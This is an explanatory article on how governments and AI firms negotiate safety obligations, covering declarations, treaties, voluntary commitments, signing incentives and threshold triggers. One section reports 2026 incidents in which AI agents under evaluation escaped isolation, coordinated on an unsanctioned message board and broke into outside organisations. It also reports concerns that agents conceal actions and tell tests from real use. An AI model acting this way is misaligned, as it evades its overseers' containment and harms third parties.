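# How coalitions of states and firms negotiate AI safety obligations

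## Who negotiates AI safety rules, and in what kinds of text

AI safety obligations are commitments by governments or companies about advanced AI systems, such as to test a model before release, report serious incidents, or keep the ability to shut a model down. Since 2023 states and firms have negotiated these commitments, sometimes separately and sometimes together, mostly in texts that no court can enforce. The parties disagree about how dangerous the technology is and want different things from an agreement. Because more demanding texts tend to attract fewer signatures, organisers soften the rules or add something else that reluctant parties want, and they have to weigh the members gained against the strength lost.

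### Why one state or one firm cannot act alone

A company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell access to it in many others. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". Governments and companies that met in Paris went further in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), declaring that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

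*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. Other governments therefore mostly legislate for models trained abroad. They can set conditions for sale in their own markets, but they have no authority over training runs in other countries. The United States likewise has no authority over training runs in China.

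Competition can keep firms from testing for safety even when they would all be better off if everyone tested. In an invented example, two developers share a market worth 100 equally. Safety testing costs a developer 5, and if only one of them tests, it also loses 15 in sales to its faster rival. Each untested model costs each firm an expected 10 through accidents and the public reaction to them. Each firm ends with 45 if both test and 30 if neither does. But if only one tests, the firm that skips the tests gets 50 + 15 − 10 = 55 and its rival gets 50 − 5 − 15 − 10 = 20. Each firm therefore earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does (55 against 45, or 30 against 20), so both end with 30 unless a common rule holds them to testing.

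Whether a developer tests its model depends on the cost of testing (*c*), the lost sales (*s*) and the expected harm to each firm from one untested model (*h*). Without an agreement, a developer tests only if *h* > *c* + *s*, which here means a harm above 20. A common rule leaves both firms better off whenever 2*h* > *c*, which means a harm above 2.5. Agreements are therefore useful when *h* is between 2.5 and 20, but the parties disagree about the value of *h*. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres warning against this kind of contest, which he called "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

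### The vocabulary of the negotiations

Suppose five states and three firms discuss a rule that requires developers to test each new model's ability to break into computer systems before they release the model. The test is an *obligation*, which is something a signatory commits to do or not to do, whether or not a court could enforce it. The eight parties form a *coalition*, a group of states, firms or both that negotiates or adopts a common text. The firms are *frontier developers* if they train some of the most capable models in existence, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do.

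One of the five states doubts the danger and cares more about buying advanced chips. The others might use *issue linkage*, refusing to settle the chip question until that state settles the testing question. They might propose a *package deal*, which puts chips, testing and a research fund into one text that every member must accept or reject as a whole. They could also offer the doubtful state a *side payment* of money or technology to accept a rule it would otherwise refuse. An *opt-out* would let it join while leaving aside some of the obligations, such as those for military models. Or the members might agree on a *contingent commitment*, which takes effect only if a named event occurs. For example, developers would delay a release if a model entered a bank's network without human help.

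Three more terms describe the outcome of the talks. *Depth* is how much an obligation changes what members would otherwise do. A testing rule is shallow, even if strictly worded, when all three firms already run the test. *Breadth* is how many of the relevant states and firms the rule binds. *Enforceability* is how well others can detect a breach and penalize the member responsible. A testing rule is easier to enforce if outside inspectors can repeat the test than if the results stay inside the firm.

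### Three dimensions of legal strength

It is more useful to ask how law-like a text is than whether it is "law". *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes this using three properties that can each be strong or weak independently of the others.

The first is how binding the commitment is, which Abbott and colleagues call "obligation", in a narrower sense than the one above. A fully binding rule subjects a party's conduct to the procedures and remedies of international law, and often of domestic law too. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which makes a mission's archives inviolable at any time and in any place, is near the top of the scale. Further down are rules with escape clauses, then rules that only require parties to "endeavor" to do something. At the bottom are texts whose drafters expressly deny any legal intent, such as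 the forest principles of 1992. Abbott and colleagues also include "contingent obligations", which allow for a party's own circumstances. These differ from the contingent commitments defined above, since a stated capability threshold can make a rule firmer.

The second property is precision. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" leaves less room for argument than "do not drive recklessly". Vague rules work tolerably well where a court can decide case by case what they require. Most international settings have no such court, so the parties a vague rule is supposed to govern end up interpreting it themselves.

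The third, delegation, is how far the parties let someone else, such as a court, an arbitrator or an administrative body, interpret and apply the rules. World Trade Organization agreements score high on all three properties. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority to a third party. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a security accord between the Cold War blocs, was moderately precise and deliberately not binding. Abbott and colleagues rank the eight possible combinations of high and low values, giving most weight to bindingness, then delegation, then precision, but they warn against treating the ranking as strict.

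None of this measures depth, or how much a rule demands. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty, and a more precise rule isn't necessarily more demanding. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow to 40 at a sign that reads "drive slowly", while a limit of 55 may not change their speed. Abbott and colleagues noted that the care states take in drafting suggests they believe binding form changes behaviour. But the scholars did not claim to have shown that it does, and they called for more evidence.

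### Five kinds of text

A *political declaration* is a public statement of shared aims. Heads of government usually sign it, as in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), but companies can sign too, and nine did so in Paris. A state that breaks its word faces criticism and perhaps political retaliation, but others cannot bring a legal claim against it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that the Paris text contains what is needed but will fail without regulators to follow it up. That may not hold for all declarations, because they sometimes lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was aspirational, but a binding covenant later spelled out much of its content.

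A *voluntary company commitment* is a promise by firms, often hosted by a government. The White House Accord of September 2026 is one example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump called it "morally binding". His AI task force has since set deadlines for parts of it, but according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, nobody knows what happens to a firm that misses them. However, the US Federal Trade Commission has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception of consumers, and it could try the same argument on a safety pledge.

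A *code of practice tied to a law* falls between a promise and a statute. The main example is the European Union's code for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025. Developers choose whether to sign it. Signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which they must otherwise show by other means. Leaving the code is not itself an offence, but the Act still applies, and developers of these models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching it.

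A *treaty* binds states, and some international organisations, under international law. A party that breaches it has a legal duty to repair the damage; if it does not, the injured state may take proportionate countermeasures, such as withdrawing trade concessions of equal value. Only an injured state has standing to complain. Most arms control treaties also let a party withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Treaties reach firms only through the laws that member states pass to implement them. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to ratify a global AI agreement in November 2027. It is unclear what kind of agreement he has in mind, because "ratify" normally refers to treaties and G20 summits ordinarily end in political declarations.

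*Domestic law* doesn't need the signature of the firms it governs. A legislature passes it, regulators and courts apply it, and a breach leads to fines or orders. California's frontier AI law of 2025, for example, allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Domestic law is the strongest of the five forms on all three dimensions, at least in countries with independent courts, but it applies only within the legislature's jurisdiction.

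### How firms differ from states as parties

Firms cannot join most treaties, so they take part in other ways. France seated executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others with heads of government at the G7 summit in June 2026. A chief executive can commit a company with one signature, while a state may need its parliament to ratify. The chief executive's successor can drop the company's commitment about as easily.

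AI developers know what their new models can do before governments do, and a government that wants to find out needs either voluntary access or a law that requires it. The US executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary access. According to Tanner and colleagues, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before release, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Firms' control over the evidence about a risk gives them an advantage in negotiations over how large that risk is.

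Competition law restricts what firms may promise one another, and states face no equivalent restriction. The US Sherman Act forbids conspiracies in restraint of trade, and European law bans agreements between firms that distort competition. Rivals that agree to delay their next models appear to be restricting supply, and a good motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A legislature can impose the same delay on all of the firms without this difficulty, which is one reason for them to want a government involved in the negotiations.

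Governments can also compel firms through legislation and purchasing. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026, for example, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) concludes from such asymmetries that states remain the decisive parties in setting agendas, negotiating and carrying out non-binding AI commitments, even when they invite many other participants.

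His evidence ends in mid-2025, and the White House Accord fits the claim badly. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceived the accord and circulated the draft before the president signed it. The accord involves a single government, so it does not refute an argument about relations among states, but it suggests that a firm can set the agenda and control the drafting when a government is content with a voluntary text.

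### The main texts, 2023 to 2026

Signatory lists for informal texts are less settled than those for treaties. The Dutch government's copy of the Paris Declaration names nine governments and nine companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, and describes the list as still open. Only the Dutch copy includes verification among the urgent priorities. It is also easy to confuse attendees with signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting convened by King Charles III. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Amazon was at the launch, but LaCasse does not name Amazon among the signatories.

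The table lists selected texts by date. It omits domestic laws, which do not need signatories, and includes one text on supply chains, the San Francisco Declaration, reported in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Absentees are listed as of signing or first reports. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) is the source for those absent from the Call for Control, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* for those absent from the Paris Declaration.

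| Date | Text | Kind | Who signed | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Political declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Russia |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Voluntary company commitment | 16 firms, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI | Most Chinese developers |
| 5 Sept 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI (opened for signature) | Treaty | First signatories included the US, the UK and the EU | China |
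| 11 Feb 2025 | Paris AI Action Summit statement | Political declaration | About 60 states and organisations, including China and India | US, UK |
| 10 July 2025 | EU code for general-purpose AI (published) | Code of practice tied to a law | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and others; xAI signed one chapter | Meta |
| July 2026 | Agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization | Treaty | 29 countries, on China's initiative | US |
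| 21 Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Political declaration | 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Singapore | US, China, UK, France |
| 29 Sept 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary company commitment | President Trump; Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris Declaration on AI safety and security | Political declaration, open to firms | Nine governments and nine firms in the Dutch copy | US, China, Google, Meta |
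| 15 Nov 2026 | San Francisco Declaration | Political declaration | US, UK, Japan, India and six other states | China |
| 4 Dec 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Voluntary company commitment | Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, among others | Press reports name neither Meta nor xAI |

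## How disagreement about the risk limits what can be agreed

The United States, China, Britain and France stayed out of the Call for Control in September 2026, but their governments view the danger differently. A party may oppose a safety rule because it thinks the harm is unlikely. It may expect the harm but doubt that the rule would prevent much of it. Or it may object to the burden of complying, especially if its rivals would bear less of it.

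Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, doubts that existential risks from AI are likely. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports his argument that recent security incidents mostly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, doubts that a worldwide agreement is the right remedy. He said in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that it would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks governments could act sooner by enforcing European law and the laws against hacking, and that the threat of prison for executives would soon end reckless conduct.

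An organiser needs to know why a party objects. New evidence of danger might persuade LeCun, but it would not persuade Spielkamp, who already wants action but thinks a treaty is the wrong kind. A party that objects to the cost may need money, or an assurance that its competitors will pay too.

### What the parties said in autumn 2026

In the text published by Finland's President, the 22 leaders pointed to AI systems that had bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They called for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could verify compliance. They did not ask for a slowdown (DCNews, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). Japan and India were absent from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global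 AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

President Trump rejects predictions that AI will cause harm, and he also objects to giving up any of the US lead to prevent it. In ChinaTechNews' *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026), he says that critics are "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". He allowed that some regulation might be needed but did not say what kind. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that at the United Nations on 22 September he rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, but promised to watch the technology through the Department of Justice. ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that four days later he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fears to warnings about global warming,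 which he calls a hoax. He said of China, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Even if Trump came to believe that the harm was likely, he would still have to be persuaded that a common rule was worth a smaller lead.

China's official texts do not dismiss the danger. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) list several of them in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, a body based in China. They write that the Chinese government advocates a balance between development and safety and has proposed guidelines that address loss of control. The report, which is not a government statement, calls for a framework centred on the United Nations and criticises export controls as zero-sum thinking. This suggests that China's main reservations concern who writes the rules and who bears the burden of them, but official texts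 of this kind give no estimate of how likely a disaster is.

That kind of objection has a precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Chinese government could see a limit on AI development set at today's capabilities in much the same way.

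Developers disagree as well. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown, and Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had made a similar statement the week before. Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026) reports that their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, argued for oversight at the United Nations in September. That month Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's decision to delay one of its models. Zuckerberg therefore seems to accept that a model can be too risky to release on schedule, but to doubt that firms need a common rule to delay it.

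The European Union's position depends on where a new rule would apply. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, signed the Call. Less than three weeks later, EU technology chief Henna Virkkunen told Reuters that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems, CNA reported. These positions are compatible if the Commission expects an international rule to add little inside Europe and more in the countries where most frontier developers train their models.

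### When a member signs

Suppose a member believes that a rule would cut the probability of a disaster by *d*, that the disaster would cost it *L*, and that complying with the rule would cost it *c*. It signs if

*d* × *L* > *c*

Doubts about the danger and doubts about the rule both lower *d*, the reduction in the chance of disaster that a member expects from the rule. A member that puts the chance of disaster at 2% cannot expect any rule to lower it by more than 2 percentage points. A member that puts the chance at 40% may also expect a reduction of only 2 points, because it thinks the rule would hardly work. The two members would vote the same way, but different evidence would change their votes.

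A hypothetical coalition of three members is considering a testing rule that takes effect only if all of them adopt it, so none can stay out and benefit from the others' testing. A disaster would cost each member 100, and the rule would cost each member 4. The worried member thinks the rule would cut the probability of disaster by 10 percentage points, the moderate member says 5, and the sceptic says 1. The worried member therefore expects a net gain of 10 − 4 = 6, and the moderate member expects a gain of 5 − 4 = 1. The sceptic expects a net loss of 3, so it refuses and the rule does not take effect.

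Weakening the rule will not persuade the sceptic if its cost and effect shrink in the same proportion. If the members halve both, the sceptic expects a benefit of 0.5 for a cost of 2, so it still expects to lose 1.5. The same holds for any proportional cut, because multiplying the benefit and the cost by the same number leaves the cost larger. Halving the rule also halves what the other two would gain.

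Weakening an obligation works when it cuts costs more than it cuts protection. Suppose that testing only the largest models costs each member 0.4 and keeps half of the original effect. The sceptic now gains 0.1, the moderate member 2.1 and the worried member 4.6, so all three sign. Without the weaker terms, the worried member would have gained nothing. Vague wording and opt-outs also lower a sceptic's costs, but they often reduce protection more.

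The worried member could instead pay the sceptic to accept the full rule. A payment of 3 would just cover the sceptic's loss, and anything more would give it a reason to sign. The worried member gains 6 from the full rule before any payment, so it would still be 3 ahead after paying 3 and would be willing to pay almost 6. This works because the members' estimated benefits total 16 and their costs total 12, which leaves enough to compensate the sceptic.

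The sceptic can exaggerate its doubts to get a larger payment, because its estimate is private. If it claims to expect no benefit, it can ask for 4 instead of 3, and the worried member will still gain by agreeing. Public statements about risk are therefore weak evidence of what a negotiator believes. A developer's warnings of danger are also weak evidence, since the developer may gain from a rule that costs its rivals more.

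### Rules that wait for a warning

A contingent commitment lets members keep their different forecasts. In the example, the three could agree that the testing rule will take effect only after a named warning event, such as an AI system disabling a power grid without instructions. They also agree that the rule, once triggered, would cut the probability of disaster by 20 points. Each member would then gain 20 − 4 = 16 from having the rule in force, and the rule would burden no one if the event never happened.

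The worried member puts the chance of the event at 50%, so it values the commitment at 0.5 × 16 = 8. The moderate member puts the chance at 25% and values the commitment at 4. The sceptic puts it at 5% and values the commitment at 0.8, and all three sign.

| Version of the rule | Worried member | Moderate member | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule now | +6 | +1 | −3 |
| Half the cost, half the effect | +3 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
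| Full rule now, worried member pays sceptic 3 | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Full rule after the warning event | +8 | +4 | +0.8 |

The sceptic signs because it thinks it will probably never have to comply. However unlikely it thinks the event is, the expected benefit of signing stays positive as long as it accepts that the rule would be worthwhile afterwards. The members still have to agree on what the event would mean, but not on whether it will happen.

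Even the worried member prefers waiting in this example. It estimates that the contingent rule gives the same expected protection as the immediate one (half of 20 points is 10 points) at half the expected cost. This assumes that the members can observe the event when it happens and that acting afterward is not too late.

If the members would notice the event only half the time, the values of waiting fall to 4, 2 and 0.4. The sceptic and the moderate member still prefer to wait, but the worried member would rather have the rule now, which is worth 6 to it. If they always notice the event but respond late, the worried member again prefers to act now once the delay removes more than a fifth of the rule's effect. If the late rule cuts the probability by less than 4 points, it is not worth its cost to anyone.

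The leaders who signed the Call for Control took a small step towards this design by asking for an institution that would convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The report in Hindustan Times indicates that they did not specify the thresholds, and a duty to meet is much weaker than a duty to act. A sceptical government could accept a duty to meet while giving up almost nothing, so a worried government would gain little from it.

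### The incidents of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems.

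These events were observable, but not promptly. Hugging Face was attacked on 11–13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic's models broke out during evaluations that dated back to April, and the public learned of the breaches at the end of July. Governments depended on the developers and the victims for most of what they knew. A rule triggered by such an event would therefore need a reporting duty that was in force before the event, and a sceptic might object to that duty as well.

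The trigger's wording also affects how easily the parties can agree that it has been met. The July attack would clearly have met a trigger of "an AI system gains unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers", but the parties could have argued for months over whether it was a "loss of control". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) uses that term for cases where people cannot dependably steer, restrict or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. OpenAI did contain its agents, though only after they had broken into another company, so a lawyer could use this definition to argue either that control was lost or that it wasn't.

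People drew different conclusions from the incidents. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) called them a "warning shot". In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries cited a series of such cases when they asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of incidents. LeCun, who did not sign their letter, saw the incidents as engineering failures. The UN panel's account allows for both readings. It treats neglected cybersecurity as the default explanation, but its more serious concern is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions.

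Trump made his remark about "things that won't happen" after the developers had disclosed these breaches, which suggests that an event will not by itself persuade a sceptic. Members have to agree in advance what the event would require them to do, while the sceptic still thinks it unlikely. The remark does not show that contingent commitments fail, since no government had promised beforehand to act if an AI system attacked a company. The July attack is of little use as a trigger in a new agreement. It has already happened, so a rule that depended on it would apply immediately, which the sceptic refuses to accept.

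Whether acting afterwards is soon enough is harder to judge. It was in July, in the narrow sense that OpenAI contained the agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that this gives no assurance about more capable systems, which may be harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do. In an earlier report, the panel wrote that policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes this as a challenge for decision-makers around the world. A contingent commitment helps somewhat, because members negotiate before the event instead of spending years on it afterwards, but it cannot help if the first unmistakable warning is the disaster itself.

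### Negotiating with a known or an unknown threshold

The members in the example know where the trigger lies because they chose it, but nobody knows at what level of capability AI systems become seriously dangerous, or whether there is a single such level. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg show why this matters in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), an experiment in which 400 students played a contribution game in groups of ten.

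Each student had ten chips that cost €0.10 each to contribute and ten that cost €1 each. Every chip in the common pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a further sum. Before contributing, the students could propose a target for the group and pledge an individual amount, but neither was binding.

Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and that missing it would cost each member €15. Others knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. A third set knew the loss was €15 but only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and a fourth set faced both uncertainties. Groups that knew the threshold usually cooperated well enough to avoid the loss, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when groups did not know the threshold.

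The payoffs explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and each of the ten members is about to contribute 15 chips, a member who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95 (the €1 cost minus the €0.05 return) but brings on a loss of €15, so nobody gains by breaking the pledge. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the member who contributes it, plus the €0.05 return, against a cost of €1. The ten members together gain €2 from the same chip, so the group would do best to contribute everything it has, but each member does better by holding back.

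Better science would change this only if it greatly narrowed the range of possible thresholds. With these payoffs, a player recovers the cost of an expensive chip only if that range spans fewer than about 16 chips, so cutting it from 100 chips to 50 would not be enough.

More vivid evidence of harm may do little to help AI negotiators cooperate. Governments learned something from the July attack about how bad an uncontrolled system could be, but very little about how much more capability would make one unstoppable. Negotiators can write a precise legal threshold into an agreement, but members will have the incentives of the known-threshold groups only if they believe the real danger begins near it. The experiment also leaves out the disagreement among governments and firms described at the start of this section, because the students in each group had the same information and stakes and shared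 the same uncertainty.

### What a shared assessment can do

Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in limiting the weapons. They think a multilateral agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar shared understanding. The three-member example suggests that somewhat less shared understanding is needed, since its members sign while still disagreeing about the forecast. But they still need to agree on what has happened and what a given event would mean, and two international bodies try to supply that common account.

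The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Its mandate is to summarise the evidence without recommending policies. The report records expert disagreement in its text, including widely differing views on how likely loss of control is. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Time magazine reported that the United States did not back the 2026 edition.

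The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write annual reports and shorter briefs, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. Military uses are outside its remit. The panel does not submit its findings to the UN for approval, whereas governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. This independence helps explain how the panel could publish a brief on the July attack by 21 September, but it also means that no government has formally endorsed the conclusions.

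The panel announced those conclusions as its own and published no vote count or minority opinion with them. Members differed in emphasis when they spoke in person. At an event in New York on the same day, panel member Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, distinguished what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports both remarks. Bengio's distinction would be useful to negotiators, who could base a trigger on what is known without first settling the dispute over the extrapolation.

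The panel's authority was in dispute from the start. When the General Assembly appointed the members, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 UN members did not vote. In the United Nations record of the meeting, Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. The vote was about who should sit on the panel, not how dangerous AI is, but a government that opposed the panel's appointment is unlikely to let it decide whether a warning event has occurred. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) gave sceptics a further argument by reporting links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies the panel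 assesses.

Rivals can instead exchange assessments directly without promising each other anything. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends this for the dialogue that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in May 2026. Technical experts would compare tests and safeguards for a short list of risks, and neither government would make its own precautions depend on the other's. The paper cites the 2024 statement in which President Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a restraint that each side already favoured for its own reasons.

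Such an exchange avoids the signing condition, because no government has to accept a burden that its own estimates do not justify. For the same reason it has little depth at first, since each side does only what it would have done alone. It could matter later if the experts' findings led a sceptical government to raise its estimate of what a rule would achieve. Even this format can fail. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the talks veered into politics and trade as a result.

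Few governments, if any, seem to have publicly changed their estimate of the danger because of either assessment. Trump rejected international control the day after the panel released its brief. His administration has since changed some of its policies. It got six companies to agree to the White House Accord, and on 11 October it stopped blocking American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. CNA reports the reversal without linking it to the panel, and a government gives up little by allowing tests abroad.

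France's conduct changed more visibly. President Emmanuel Macron did not join the Call in September, and that same week he told the General Assembly that France meant to take part in the race to build frontier models, while also asking for more capacity to audit them (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's own declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety, and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Macron may have become more worried about the risk in those weeks, but he had already called for stronger oversight in September and may have preferred a text that France had written.

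## How texts are drafted so that sceptics can sign

In the testing example, the sceptic signed once the rule covered only the largest models, because this change reduced the rule's cost more than its effect. People negotiating AI agreements rarely have such figures. Instead, they find the wording a reluctant party objects to and replace it with wording it can accept. The Seoul commitments of 2024 let each company decide how much risk is too much, and the Council of Europe's AI convention lets states choose how to deal with private companies. The Call for Control of 2026 leaves open what kind of institution would oversee AI and where it would sit.

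### Letting each company set its own limit

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. The organisers wanted developers to name the point at which a model would be too dangerous to release. A single limit would have been hard to write because there was no agreed way to measure the danger. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies with different scales. The companies negotiated in private, so it is unclear which would have refused a common limit. But any such limit would have forced some of them to change plans they had just adopted.

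The commitments avoid this problem by not specifying a limit. Each company promises to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and to explain how it chose them. It also promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards cannot keep the risks below those thresholds. Home governments may advise on the thresholds, but the company decides and can later change them. The promise to stop is demanding in form, but how much it restricts a company depends on where that company sets its thresholds.

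Suppose outside evaluators score a new model's skill at cyberattacks at 60 out of 100. A developer with a threshold of 50 must add safeguards or hold the model back. A rival with a threshold of 80 can release an equally capable model without added safeguards, and both have kept their commitments. If the cautious developer loses sales as a result, it has a reason to raise its own threshold to 80. OpenAI allowed for such competitive pressure in the 2025 version of its safety policy, which permits it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to announce any change.

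The companies were supposed to publish their policies by the Paris summit in February 2025. By December 2025, the evaluation organisation METR counted twelve that had done so, out of twenty signatories. None of the twelve was Chinese. The deadline was the most precise part of the commitments and the part on which outsiders could most easily tell who had fallen short.

The policies of 2025 differed in what they measured as well as in how strict they were. OpenAI used two levels of capability, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High level needed safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needed them during development. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. A new model arguably wouldn't meet that test if rival models already offered the same help, so Meta's limit could loosen as the whole field advances. xAI set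 numerical limits, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests they were supposed to refuse and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Outsiders can check these limits more easily than Meta's, but the honesty limit is lenient, since a model could lie 49% of the time and still meet it.

### The Chinese version leaves out the limit

The British and Korean organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu AI signed there. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments at home. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) finds that these commitments are similar to those in the Seoul text, and in places identically worded. Both groups of companies promised to red-team their models (attack them to find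 severe threats), be open about what the models can do, and set up internal safety structures.

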